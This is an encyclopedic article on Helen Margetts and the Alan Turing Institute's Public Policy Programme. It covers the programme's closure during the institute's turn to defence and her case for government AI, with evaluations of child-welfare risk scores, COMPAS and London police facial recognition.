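# Helen Margetts, the Alan Turing Institute's Public Policy Programme and its research agenda on AI in government

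## Helen Margetts and the Turing's Public Policy Programme, 2018 to 2026

Helen Margetts is a British political scientist who studies how digital technology changes government. In 2018 she founded the Public Policy Programme at the Alan Turing Institute in London to research data science and artificial intelligence (AI) for government, and she directed it until June 2025. She has argued, in a 2019 *Nature* comment and a 2022 *Daedalus* essay, that governments should develop AI for their own tasks, with their own experts and under stricter ethical standards than firms apply. The programme lost both of its directors in 2025, during an institute-wide overhaul, and the institute no longer counts public policy among its main research areas. Margetts now works at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE).

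The Alan Turing Institute ("the Turing") is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. David Cameron's government set it up in 2015 for data science, and AI joined its remit two years later, according to BBC News' *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. It is an independent charity backed by more than a dozen universities, so ministers do not run it. But it depends heavily on public money, and its main funder is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC).

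Much of the programme's work involved machine learning, software that finds patterns in data and uses them to classify or predict, instead of following rules written by hand. An older benefits system might apply a list of "if this, then that" instructions, while a machine-learning system would compare a new claim with thousands of past ones and flag it if it resembled the fraudulent ones. In *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*, an interview with Anya Pearson for *Political Quarterly*, Margetts contrasted machine learning with bureaucracy, which she described as a set of rules for how an organisation behaves. Early computer systems also followed rules, which anyone could scrutinise, but a data-driven system is closer to a black box. The phrase "algorithmic governance" annoys her because data-driven systems are less algorithmic than the earlier rule-based ones.

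After a mathematics degree at Bristol, Margetts worked as a programmer and systems analyst at Rank Xerox, then went to LSE in 1989 to study politics and public policy. She told Pearson that nobody on the master's course ever mentioned computers, although she assumed that government must have large systems somewhere. She wanted to find out where they were and how they were shaping government. She completed a PhD in Government in 1996. She directed the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that studies digital technology and society, from October 2011 to April 2018, according to the institute's *Professor Helen Margetts*.

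### What the programme set out to do

The Turing launched the programme on 9 May 2018. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *OII's Professor Helen Margetts to lead new programme* (2018), set out three ambitious aims: to work with policy-makers on "wicked" problems that had gone unsolved for years, to work out how officials could use data ethically when making policy, and to win back government's role as a leader in technology. Governments had adopted large computer systems early, in the 1960s, and public investment had helped to produce the internet and the iPhone. Margetts was more guarded, calling the new methods "technically daunting for government" and warning that they brought moral dilemmas and bias.

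Oxford seconded Margetts to the Turing for most of her time, and she kept her Oxford chair. Cosmina Dorobantu, who had earlier worked on business strategy at Google, co-founded the programme. She was its deputy director at first and later its co-director. In a declaration of interests on her Oxford profile, Margetts stated that the programme took money only from public sources, most of it from the EPSRC. (The declaration is still in the present tense, as if she held the post today.)

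Dorobantu, in *Rethink government with data science and AI*, a slide presentation from about the end of 2019, set out four aims:

- Use data science and AI to inform policy-making. Dorobantu's favourite case was the pandemic, when, as she later told the news site UKAuthority, epidemiological models and economic models did not talk to each other. She wanted models in which an official could see what a health measure would do to the economy, and the reverse.
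- Improve the provision of public services. The programme's 2024 study of how much government paperwork AI could automate belongs here.
- Build ethical foundations for the use of AI in policy-making. This meant guidance for public bodies that were thinking of using such systems, including a 2019 guide to AI ethics and safety.
- Contribute to the policy that governs AI, whoever uses it. The Turing led the pilot of the AI Standards Hub, for example, a UK initiative on technical standards for AI, with the country's standards body and its national measurement laboratory.

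The team found its projects by meeting hundreds of policy-makers and asking about their problems. According to Dorobantu's slides, it first asked what questions kept them up at night and why they could not answer them. It then asked whether the Turing could help, what data the officials could access, what expertise they already had, how the work would benefit society and what ethical problems it would raise. Each project therefore started from something an official did not know, and the team chose the technique afterwards. The projects ranged from mapping urban trees to measuring the abuse that Premier League footballers receive on Twitter.

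The team was unwilling to take on some requests. Local authorities were trying to use machine learning to identify children at risk, and Dorobantu told UKAuthority that she "wouldn't dare" offer to build them such a system. She said that minorities are over-represented in the records, and that a middle-class white child at risk is less likely to appear in them. The records also list harms but not what is good about a child's family.

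By the time of the slides, seven staff oversaw more than 25 projects involving over 65 academics from ten universities. Seventy public bodies had asked the programme for help, including 13 government departments, nine local authorities and eight police forces. One reason for the demand was that departments had few specialists of their own. Dorobantu's team searched LinkedIn in October 2019 and found 37 people in data scientist roles at the Department for Education, 13 at the Home Office and one at the Department of Health and Social Care. The count excluded people without a LinkedIn profile, so the true numbers were probably higher, though still low.

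The programme later grew substantially. Dorobantu told UKAuthority that it had about 50 researchers, and that core funding through the Turing let it respond to government bodies fairly quickly and do some projects for free. She said a consultancy might build the same system for 20 departments, whereas her researchers wanted to build it once, train the officials and hand it over. According to LSE (2025), the programme in its final form had more than 55 full-time researchers and had worked with over 100 public sector organisations, from the United Nations and the World Bank to local councils. LSE also called it the world's largest research programme on AI for the public sector, but it did so when announcing that it had hired Dorobantu, and it offered no comparison with other programmes.

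### Cuts, departures and the turn to defence

The Turing was in difficulty before any minister stepped in. In 2024 a panel of independent experts reviewed its first five years and saw clear value in its work, but judged its governance a "hindrance" to its role as a national institute, Times Higher Education reported. At the end of that year 93 staff signed a letter expressing no confidence in the leadership team. In March 2025 the chief executive, Jean Innes, told the *Financial Times* that the institute would move to "a small number of problems". A month later its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said it would take forward 22 of 104 projects.

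Margetts stopped directing the programme in June 2025. No reason for her leaving appears in Pearson's interview or LSE's later announcements, so these sources don't confirm that the cuts or the government pushed her out, as the timing might suggest. She also left before the government made its best-known intervention.

That came in July, when Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, wrote to the Turing's chair, Douglas Gurr. Kyle wanted the institute to centre its work on defence, national security and "sovereign" capability, meaning AI that the UK controls itself. Its other activity "would need to be reoriented to support this renewed focus", he wrote, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. He also suggested a change of leadership and tied further government investment to delivery of what he had asked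 for. This mattered to the institute, which was one year into a five-year, £100 million public funding package.

Innes and Gurr agreed to step up the defence work. The Stack reported in August that they also insisted work on the environment and healthcare would continue, at least where it suited the government's priorities and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. Public policy was not among the areas they named.

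On 3 September a member of the House of Lords asked about the programme by name in a written question, which the website Parallel Parliament reproduces in *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). The peer inferred the programme's "potential closure" from the departure of both co-directors, and asked what assessment the government had made of it and of what closure would mean for the institute's charitable mission. Innes announced her resignation the next day, and Kyle lost the science post in a reshuffle the same month. Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied on 19 September that the Turing was consulting on how to concentrate on fewer projects, that it was an independent organisation handling the matter internally, and that the government would go on making sure it delivered value for money. He did not mention the programme. In another answer, which Parallel Parliament dates to 18 September,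 he said more directly that the institute needed to move away from a broad portfolio of projects.

Gurr and other senior managers allegedly told staff at a meeting after Innes resigned that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. This second-hand account, from Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025), comes closer to an explanation. If it is accurate, the programme's whole field had fallen out of favour.

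The Turing launched its new science and innovation programme in late October, and Claridge (2025) reported the launch on the 28th in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*. By then the institute had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that did not fit the new direction, although Girolami's figures in April had implied 82. Computer Weekly's report gives only the total for the whole institute, so we cannot tell from it how many of the 78 were Margetts's.

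The Public Policy Programme seems to be defunct in practice, and mainly its website remains. The Alan Turing Institute still had the programme's impact page online in 2026, but the newest item on it dated from February 2025. The site's main research menu lists defence and national security, environment and sustainability, health, and fundamental research, with a link to "other research programmes" underneath. Public policy is also missing from the mission areas in an October 2026 job advert in The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results*. LSE was already writing about the programme in the past tense in September 2025. The impact page has no closure notice, so it is hard to say exactly when the programme ended.

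### The institute's critics

Nearly all the public criticism was aimed at the Turing as a whole. The sharpest came from Alex Chalmers, an editor at the magazine *Works in Progress*, in UnHerd (2025) in August. He wrote that the institute had grown out of universities that were long absent from pioneering AI research. He also wrote that it had been slow to see the importance of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and had often seemed to get lost in highly politicised debates about ethics. He had a higher opinion of its defence team, which hired from outside academia and worked directly with the security services. In July, a think tank, the Centre for British Progress, had called for the Turing to be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", in the words of UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from 'ground up', says think tank* (2025).

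Chalmers gave no examples for either charge, and he wrongly predicted that the Turing's leaders would wait for the pressure to pass; the chief executive resigned within three weeks. But the institute's public funder was also critical. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes the EPSRC, published a midterm review over the Easter weekend of 2026. The panel recognised scientific excellence but concluded that "overall strategic alignment and value for money are not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The panel recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, as well as outside scientific scrutiny and a value-for-money framework agreed with the EPSRC.

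On 30 November 2026, *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that reviewers now saw "positive progress" at the institute. George Williamson, who became chief executive in May, has made sovereign AI a theme. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reported his argument that the UK should not depend on foreign systems that someone else could cut off. In October the institute advertised for a distinguished scientist in "sovereign language modelling", the subject Chalmers said it had neglected.

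Staff and their allies objected to focusing the Turing almost entirely on defence, though they did not claim that it was well run. Many of them had signed the letter against its leadership, and some took a complaint to the Charity Commission. One employee told Times Higher Education in September 2025 that a single focus was "too narrow" for a national institute, because the value of AI lies in how many areas it applies to. Chalmers acknowledged that academics had attacked Kyle's letter as an intrusion on their freedom. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, accepted some defence work but called a near-exclusive focus on it "a perversion of what the original mission of the Turing was". He wanted the institute to give the government dispassionate advice on the ethical use and regulation of AI, which is close to what the Public Policy Programme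 did.

Neither Chalmers nor UKRI's summary of the review names the programme, and a judgement on the value for money of the whole institute is little evidence about one part of it. The complaint about ethics is more relevant, since ethical foundations were one of the programme's four aims. Chalmers also listed online safety, on which the programme worked with the regulator Ofcom, among the subjects that Kyle wanted the Turing to drop. But public bodies adopted a good deal of the ethics work. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, wrote guidance with the programme on explaining decisions made with AI, and in December 2024 the Council of Europe adopted a method from Turing researchers for assessing the risks AI systems pose to human rights. This is decent evidence that officials wanted the work, but adoption alone doesn't show whether it made any government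 system fairer.

### The move to LSE

Margetts spent the academic year 2025–26 on sabbatical from Oxford, as a visiting professor and senior adviser at LSE's Data Science Institute. Dorobantu joined her there in September 2025 as a professor in practice. In March 2026 LSE (2026) announced two more arrivals from the Turing: Florian Ostmann, who had been the programme's director of AI governance and regulatory innovation, and Chris Thomas, who had led a project on how ready regulators were for AI.

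On 22 June 2026, LSE appointed Margetts Professor of Political Science and Public Policy and director of the Data Science Institute, with Dorobantu as co-director (LSE, 2026). The announcement implies that she is leaving the Oxford chair she had held since 2004. She keeps a tie to Oxford as a senior research fellow at Mansfield College, where she was previously a professorial fellow.

Her main task is to turn the Data Science Institute into a larger institute. LSE first called the planned institute the Global Institute for Technology and Society, but by November 2026 LSE's *Latest news from the Data Science Institute* called it the Global Institute for Frontier Technologies and Society, which matches the acronym GIFTS on LSE's fundraising page, *Frontier technologies*. The June announcement set no opening date, and in August LSE was still preparing the launch, according to The Korea Times'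 *LSE says global challenges in AI era demand stronger social sciences* (2026). The institute is to study AI governance, democracy, labour markets and public trust, among other subjects.

The Public Policy Programme took only public funds, whereas LSE is looking for "founding partners" to invest in the new institute. The existing Data Science Institute has £3.7 million from the LSE graduate Stuart Roden and his family. The MacArthur Foundation has given $2 million for an annual forum on AI and the social sciences, and in September 2026 LSE announced $1.5 million from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, for research on AI and the economy.

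## What AI can do for government: detection, prediction and simulation

Margetts made her case for AI in government in two texts: *Rethink government with AI* (2019), a three-page comment in *Nature* written with Dorobantu, and *Rethinking AI for Good Governance* (2022), a longer essay in *Daedalus*. Both start from the observation that governments hold large amounts of transactional data, the records left by people's dealings with the state, but have little tradition of learning from it. A vehicle-licensing authority, for example, knows what car someone owns, how many accidents they have had and whether they pay their road tax on time. Policy-makers have mostly relied on surveys and official statistics instead. Margetts traces this habit to paper bureaucracy, in which an official could look up one person's file but could not analyse everyone's. Many governments' older computer systems have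 the same limitation.

The 2019 comment listed three uses for this data: personalised services, forecasting and simulation. Personalised services adapt what the state offers to someone's circumstances and past dealings with it, much as firms target advertising. In New Zealand, for example, the SmartStart app gives expectant parents information from across government and lets them apply for a birth certificate on their phones, though this seems closer to a well-designed form than to AI. Dorobantu and Margetts (2021), in *AI for policy*, gave a list of five that kept personalisation and added detection and ethics. The 2022 essay cut the list to detection, prediction and simulation. Margetts didn't explain why she dropped personalisation, but she probably hadn't changed her mind about it, since a 2023 white paper she co-wrote mentions it again.

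### Detection

Detection means using AI to find behaviour or conditions that a government needs to know about, such as fraud or online abuse. The usual tool is a classifier, software that learns to sort items into categories from examples people have already sorted. To build one for online abuse, researchers label a set of posts as abusive or harmless, train the software to tell them apart and run it on new posts. Offenders keep changing their tactics to avoid detection, so the researchers have to keep updating the classifier.

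Margetts's example from financial regulation is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market. The commission uses a model to identify companies that may be manipulating their reported earnings. The model is trained on past company filings, using indicators such as whether a firm has had to restate its earnings and whether the regulator has acted against it before. It is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a series of simple questions about a filing. Someone still has to establish whether the companies it flags broke the rules. Because the model is trained on cases that regulators already know about, it may well miss a new kind of fraud.

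### Predicting demand and predicting people

Prediction uses past data to estimate what will happen next. Aggregate predictions estimate future demand, such as how many places an area will need in its schools, prisons or children's homes. A bad forecast wastes money or leaves a shortage, but it doesn't single out individuals. Margetts cited an investigation that found 15% of UK local authorities were already building some predictive capability in 2018, for instance to aim safety measures at the streets with the most demand for emergency services.

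The best figures in the *Nature* comment come from Las Vegas, where the city's health department and the University of Rochester developed an alternative to choosing restaurants for inspection at random. Their system applied machine learning to social-media data to identify places where diners seemed to be falling ill. The researchers estimated that it could prevent over 9,000 food poisonings and nearly 560 hospital admissions a year. These figures are projections, and no one had measured a reduction of that size.

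Margetts called individual prediction, which assigns a risk to one person, "much more controversial". She thought a council that had forecast how many children were likely to be at risk would naturally go on to ask "which children?", but she doubted that the method could answer this. She wrote that even a 95% risk of abuse leaves a chance that nothing will happen, and that what a 65% risk means for one child is highly ambiguous.

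Suppose that 100 children each have a score of 65% and that the model's percentages are accurate on average. About 65 of them will suffer abuse and about 35 will not. Because all 100 have the same score, social workers need other information to tell the two groups apart. Without it, they could intervene in every case and intrude on about 35 families unnecessarily, or intervene in none and leave about 65 children to be abused. Margetts and Dorobantu raised a related problem in 2019 when they asked whether the state should spend more or less on a pupil with a 60% or even a 98% chance of dropping out.

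Real scores can be weaker than the one in Margetts's example. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a child-protection tool in Colorado that scores children from 1 to 20 on their risk of being taken into foster care within two years. A score of 20 corresponds to a 48% chance, and a score of 15 to only 14%. A 48% chance may justify visiting the family, but it would not justify removing the child.

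For this reason, the line between aggregate and individual prediction seems slightly misplaced. The Las Vegas system picked out individual restaurants, and in 2021 Dorobantu and Margetts gave restaurants and water pipes as examples of individual-level prediction. *Building resilience in government using data science*, a 2023 white paper by Bennett, Dorobantu and colleagues, praises Scotland's SPARRA tool, which gives about 80% of the population a monthly score for their risk of emergency hospital admission. Family doctors use the scores to adjust medicines or refer patients. A wrong SPARRA score may lead to an unnecessary appointment, whereas a wrong score in child protection could help to start an investigation that the family never asked for. How the state uses a score and whether the person can refuse probably matter more than whether the prediction is about an individual.

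### The Pittsburgh tool and its evaluations

The best-known child-welfare score comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) describe how it works in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. A staff member reads the allegation and the family's history, then runs the tool, which uses linked county records to produce a score from 1 to 20. The system recommends an investigation by default for the highest scores, but a supervisor can override it. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, as opposed to neglect, whatever the score. Margetts called the tool the "most feted" of its kind, but pointed out that it relied on an all-round view of families' dealings with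 the state that local authorities rarely have.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says on its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page that the score estimates the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. But the model predicts removal from home, which is a decision that officials and courts make. If they have been too quick to remove some groups of children, the model will learn that pattern. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) describes this as a general problem, because agencies often can't observe the outcome they care about and predict a proxy instead. Investigations also complicate prediction, because one that brings a family help changes the outcome the model is meant to predict.

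Critics have focused on which families the tool flags. In January 2023 Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report that the US Justice Department was scrutinising the tool after complaints that it could discriminate against families with disabilities. *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, by the human rights research group HRDAG, warned that an unfair flag can lead to a child entering foster care and a long fight for custody. In spring 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple who allege that the agency took their child because of their disabilities. The defendants are all people, but NCCPR (2026), a campaign group that opposes such tools, expects the algorithm to be on trial too if the case isn't settled.

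The tool's defenders reply that people decide badly without it. Erin Dalton, the department's director, said that nobody should have to make some 15,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information", NCJA reported. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Staff had been 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. The tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points and roughly halved the gap in removals within three months. These results count against the claim that the tool made racial disparities worse. But two of the three researchers helped to build it, and their measure of mistaken decisions again relies on removals.

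Grimon and Mills's trial in Colorado is stronger evidence, because it was randomised and used hospital records to measure harm. It covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. The team deciding whether to investigate could see a score from a tool modelled on Pittsburgh's, but only for randomly chosen families. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the other children, although staff investigated about the same number of families overall. The result for the combined index of harm was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Black children made up about 4% of the sample, so the trial provides little evidence about race. The tool's developers supplied the scores and the random assignments.

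Staff in Colorado did not investigate high-scoring children more often with the tool than before, and their notes suggest that having the score let them think more about what had recently changed in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that staff with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. The trial therefore supports showing a score to experienced people who know its limits, which is compatible with Margetts's doubts about what the score means for an individual child.

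English researchers were much less encouraged. In January 2020 the Public Policy Programme and Oxford's Rees Centre published *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care* for What Works for Children's Social Care, a research body. Leslie, Holmes and colleagues (2020) asked whether it was ethical for councils to use machine learning in this field at all, whether they could do it right and what should happen next. They gave three reasons why its use might not be justified even if the software worked: austerity, councils and staff who weren't ready, and cycles of poverty and discrimination. They didn't call for a ban, but made eight recommendations, including national requirements for responsible design and use, the consent of those affected, and models that look at a family's strengths as well as its risks. The Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics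 tools* includes an ethics stage, but councils aren't legally required to follow the guidance.

What Works then tested the technique itself with four English councils. Clayton, Sanders and colleagues (2021) reported in *Machine learning in children's services* that none of the 24 models reached the precision score of 0.65 set in advance, which was already lower than the researchers would recommend for real use. According to Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds*, the models on average missed four out of five children at risk, and when they flagged a child they were wrong six times out of ten. Hackney council in London had already dropped a commercial system in late 2019 because it had not delivered the expected benefits.

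The English and American results can both be right. The Colorado model's developers had around 500,000 past cases from across the state to train it on, while each English council had only its own records. What Works also checked whether the predictions came true, whereas Grimon and Mills checked whether children were better off when staff could see the predictions. The work described here includes no trial of the tools' effect on children in an English council, so the case against using them in England rests on their poor accuracy.

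### COMPAS and the case against scoring people

COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal courts, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. A 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica found that it produced twice as many false positives (people marked as high risk who did not reoffend) for Black defendants as for white ones. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) points out that COMPAS was right only about 65% of the time. *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (2017) found it only slightly better than a model based on prior offences, which a judge can read in a criminal record without buying software.

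Margetts was also interested in how such a score affects the people who use it. She cited a case study in which court staff valued COMPAS because it seemed "research-based" and made them feel less uncertain. A mediocre prediction that makes a judge more confident could easily do more harm than no prediction. The Colorado teams had training on this danger, and the whole group had to agree on the final decision.

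The general objection is that human lives are hard to predict, and more data or better software may not help much. In one American study, researchers used almost 13,000 pieces of information on each child from some 4,000 families to try to predict six life outcomes. The most complicated methods did no better than much simpler ones, according to Rights for Children's *Bad decisions*. A second objection would hold even if accuracy improved. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) shows mathematically that the measurements that best predict an outcome are almost never the best ones for choosing how to change it. For example, a school may know who is likely to drop out without knowing whether tutoring, money or a different timetable would help.

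### Simulation

Simulation is meant to answer that last kind of question, usually for whole populations, by trying out a policy in a computer model before applying it to people. Governments can also run randomised trials, but Margetts notes that these are slow and expensive, and that it can seem unfair to give something to one group and withhold it from another.

Her preferred method is agent-based modelling, which she also calls agent computing. Researchers create many simulated individuals or firms, give them rules of behaviour and let them interact, then change a policy and run the model again. Economists developed the method in the 1960s and 1970s, but their "toy models" contained hardly any data and did very badly when tested against real situations. Margetts thinks large-scale data has changed this, and cites a model with 120 million firms and workers.

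In the programme's work on policing, Dan Birks led a project that simulated the demand on police day by day and used an agent-based model to represent the police available to meet it. A police manager could vary the number of officers in the model and see how the service changed, without changing real staffing. Leeds Institute for Data Analytics' *The Turing Public Policy Programme at Leeds* describes the models as proof of concept, so they showed that the approach was feasible but did not show that it improved policing.

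Another model is designed to work out how a developing country should divide its efforts among health, education, transport and other areas to meet the United Nations' development goals. Government advisers in Mexico were using it by 2019, and by 2022 Margetts reported that the United Nations Development Programme was using it to help other countries set priorities.

### Joining up the models after COVID-19

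Margetts's main argument for building such models in advance came from the pandemic. In the UK, data on deaths became available only several weeks after people died. Governments designing rescue packages lacked figures detailed enough to show which industries needed the money. Health and economic modellers worked separately, which Dorobantu also complained about. Margetts proposed integrated models that would use current data and cover several policy areas at once.

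In August 2022 MacArthur, Dorobantu and Margetts, in *Resilient government requires data science reform*, turned this into three recommendations in *Nature Human Behaviour*:

- Give citizens a central part in deciding how governments collect data, and get more out of the data that already exists. One technique is transfer learning, in which a model reuses what it has learned in a place or policy area with plenty of data in another that has little.
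- Use ensembles, groups of models that make different assumptions, and base decisions on their combined output. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention forecasts influenza and COVID-19 in this way.
- Prefer models that represent cause and effect to "black boxes", however accurate the black boxes are.

The third recommendation relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". On the bottom rung, a model finds patterns, such as which pupils tend to leave school. On the second, it estimates what would happen if the school gave them a mentor. On the third, it estimates whether a pupil who left would have stayed if they had had a mentor. MacArthur and colleagues argue that models on the bottom rung should not inform sensitive or high-stakes decisions. This would exclude a tool like Pittsburgh's, which predicts removals but does not estimate what an investigation would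 achieve.

The 2023 white paper repeats the advice on causes and ensembles, and also recommends ethical safeguards, more work across disciplines, and having data systems and models ready before a crisis. It argues that from the 1980s many western governments prioritised saving money and cut the spare capacity that would have helped them cope with shocks. Models kept ready for the next pandemic are also spare capacity that costs money in the years without one, and the white paper doesn't estimate how much.

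Ensembles may also do less than the authors hope. Combining twenty forecasts of flu cases works because they all predict the same thing. A health model and an economic model predict different things. Even if both are right, ministers still have to make a political decision about how much unemployment to accept to prevent a death, though a joint model could show them that trade-off much more clearly than they saw it in 2020.

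### How far governments can rely on simulations

An agent-based model works out the consequences of the rules its builders gave it. If the builders are wrong about how people respond to a lockdown or a wage cut, a bigger model with better data can still mislead. Margetts quotes researchers who want to build "societal digital twins", or virtual copies of a society, but warn that these are "a long way from being able to simulate real human systems". Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that modellers often built pandemic simulations in haste and that the results were very uncertain. They advise governments to use models to find general principles and to avoid "dubious attempts to predict the unpredictable".

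Official use of simulation looks modest so far. In 2019 the Bank of England was modelling the housing market to test measures against financial risk. The programme's researchers worked with the UK's business department to build a model of the labour market in which thousands of simulated employees move between jobs, and by 2023 they were adapting the code so that officials could run it themselves. They also produced Pandemia, which runs on a laptop and can simulate the spread of a disease among hundreds of millions of people. These accounts describe what the tools can do, but none includes an example of a policy that turned out better because officials had simulated it first.

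Governments do not routinely try policies out in advance. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service in England and Wales that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014 without a pilot. The ministry paid private companies according to reoffending figures that took two years to arrive and could not show which company was responsible. The number of repeat offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. A simulation might have helped, but so would asking probation officers. Gilbert, who supports using AI in policy-making, says that anybody working directly in the field could have explained why the reform would fail.

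## Why AI in government needs its own standards and expertise

Margetts argues that a government needs a different kind of AI from a firm because it makes different decisions. Biased customer targeting by Amazon may cause offence, but a biased decision about a prison sentence or a benefits claim does far more harm. She also thinks that people accept knowing very little about how a search engine ranks its results, but rightly expect to understand a decision about their benefits or health care. In 2019 Margetts and Dorobantu gave the more practical reason that a failed public project erodes trust and makes it harder to govern afterwards, whereas a bad film recommendation does Netflix almost no harm.

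These premises show that the state's decisions matter a great deal, but not that it needs stricter standards than a firm whose decisions are equally serious, such as a bank that uses software to refuse mortgages. The argument also needs the premise, which Margetts leaves unstated, that citizens can't go elsewhere. Someone who is refused a mortgage can try another bank, but there is only one tax authority, and the state can use force.

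The extra premise seems sound, but it narrows the conclusion. A council system that sorts emails about bin collections hardly needs a stricter standard than a shop's system, while a private firm with a monopoly might need one as strict as the state's. The standard should probably depend more on how serious the decision is and whether the person affected can refuse it than on who owns the software.

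### The facial-recognition trial of 2017

Margetts and Dorobantu's main example of public-sector AI going wrong is a 2017 trial of facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival, which attracts about a million visitors. The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, used software that turns each passing face into a set of measurements and compares them with photographs on a watchlist. If the similarity is above a chosen threshold, the software alerts the police.

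The software flagged 35 matches. Human reviewers ruled out 30, and police stopped the remaining five people. The software had misidentified four of them. It had identified the fifth correctly, but the police then realised that their list was out of date and they no longer wanted this person for a crime.

One of the 35 matches was correct (3%), as was one of the five stops (20%), and none of the matches led police to anyone they still wanted. The reviewers caught 30 of the software's 34 mistakes but let four through. Better software would not have solved everything, because even a correct match against an old list can lead police to someone they have no reason to stop.

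Margetts and Dorobantu saw five problems in the trial. The software was inaccurate, and they expected other public bodies to have similar trouble because those bodies lack experts and can't match private salaries. The stakes were high because the state loses public trust when it fails. The Met didn't release figures on how many carnival-goers knew about the cameras, or explain how it collected and stored the data. Scanning a large law-abiding crowd to find a handful of suspects might be inappropriate in any case. Finally, the Met had not tested the software for racial bias, although there were already clear signs that such algorithms were less accurate for Black people. Over-policing also puts some groups on police lists more often, which would worsen the effect of any inaccuracy.

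### Facial recognition in London since the trial

The software is now far more accurate. The Metropolitan Police's *Carnival sees a reduction in serious violence as officers make 528 arrests* says 97 alerts led to 61 arrests at the 2025 carnival. Its *Notting Hill Carnival policing operation* reports 214 alerts and 121 arrests in 2026. The other alerts weren't necessarily mistakes, because officers also use the system to check on registered sex offenders, 86 of whom they stopped in 2026. South West Londoner found in deployment records that the share of alerts across London that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. In the 2017 trial it was 97%. The Met also quotes a figure of 0.0003%, which is the share of all scanned faces that produced a false alert.

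It is harder to tell whether the system is fair. In the year to September 2025 it scanned over three million faces and produced ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was 30%, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 600 times, compared with about once in 18 if it was half.

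Even a real imbalance wouldn't prove that the software is worse at recognising Black faces. A false alert means that a passer-by resembles someone on the watchlist, so a list with many Black people will produce more false alerts for Black people even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. The Met relies on tests by the National Physical Laboratory, which it says found the system balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds it uses. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* reported that a professor who studies police surveillance disputes this. The test recorded no false matches at the Met's usual threshold of 0.64, which is encouraging about accuracy, but a test without errors can't show which groups the errors would affect.

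None of the ten false alerts led to an arrest, and officers spoke to the people they stopped for less than five minutes. In an earlier, more serious case in February 2024, the cameras wrongly matched Shaun Thompson to someone on the watchlist. Officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. Thompson and the campaign group Big Brother Watch took the Met to court and lost. The judges found that the Met's policy complied with human rights law, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

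The Met has meanwhile expanded its use of the technology beyond the carnival. From October 2025 to March 2026 it piloted fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people walked past and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. The OECD's *London Police's AI Facial Recognition Leads to 173 Arrests, Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026) recorded one misidentification. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same period a year earlier, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the fall came from the cameras.

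In June 2026 the Met announced dozens of fixed cameras for central London by the end of the year. In November it was trialling handheld facial recognition with 100 officers, which Big Brother Watch (2026) criticised for scanning people without their consent. There is still no dedicated law. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) reported that the director of the human rights group Liberty called for a pause until the government passes the one it has promised. Margetts and Dorobantu's complaint that scanning crowds is costly and labour-intensive has therefore lost much of its force. But they also doubted whether it is appropriate, and that question is more pressing now that accurate software gives police more reason to use it.

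### A public ethos for AI

Margetts's general remedy is a public ethos for AI, meaning that governments should build fairness, transparency and accountability into their digital systems. She takes the idea from the public service ethos of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, which valued honesty and fairness and was supposed to limit corruption, waste and incompetence. It was also meant to set officials apart from politicians and from an increasingly corrupt private sector. Margetts thinks it lost its influence as computers replaced officials and outside contractors took over the computers. Unlike an official, software can't hold values or be dismissed for betraying them, so in practice the ethos has to apply to the people who commission, build and check a system.

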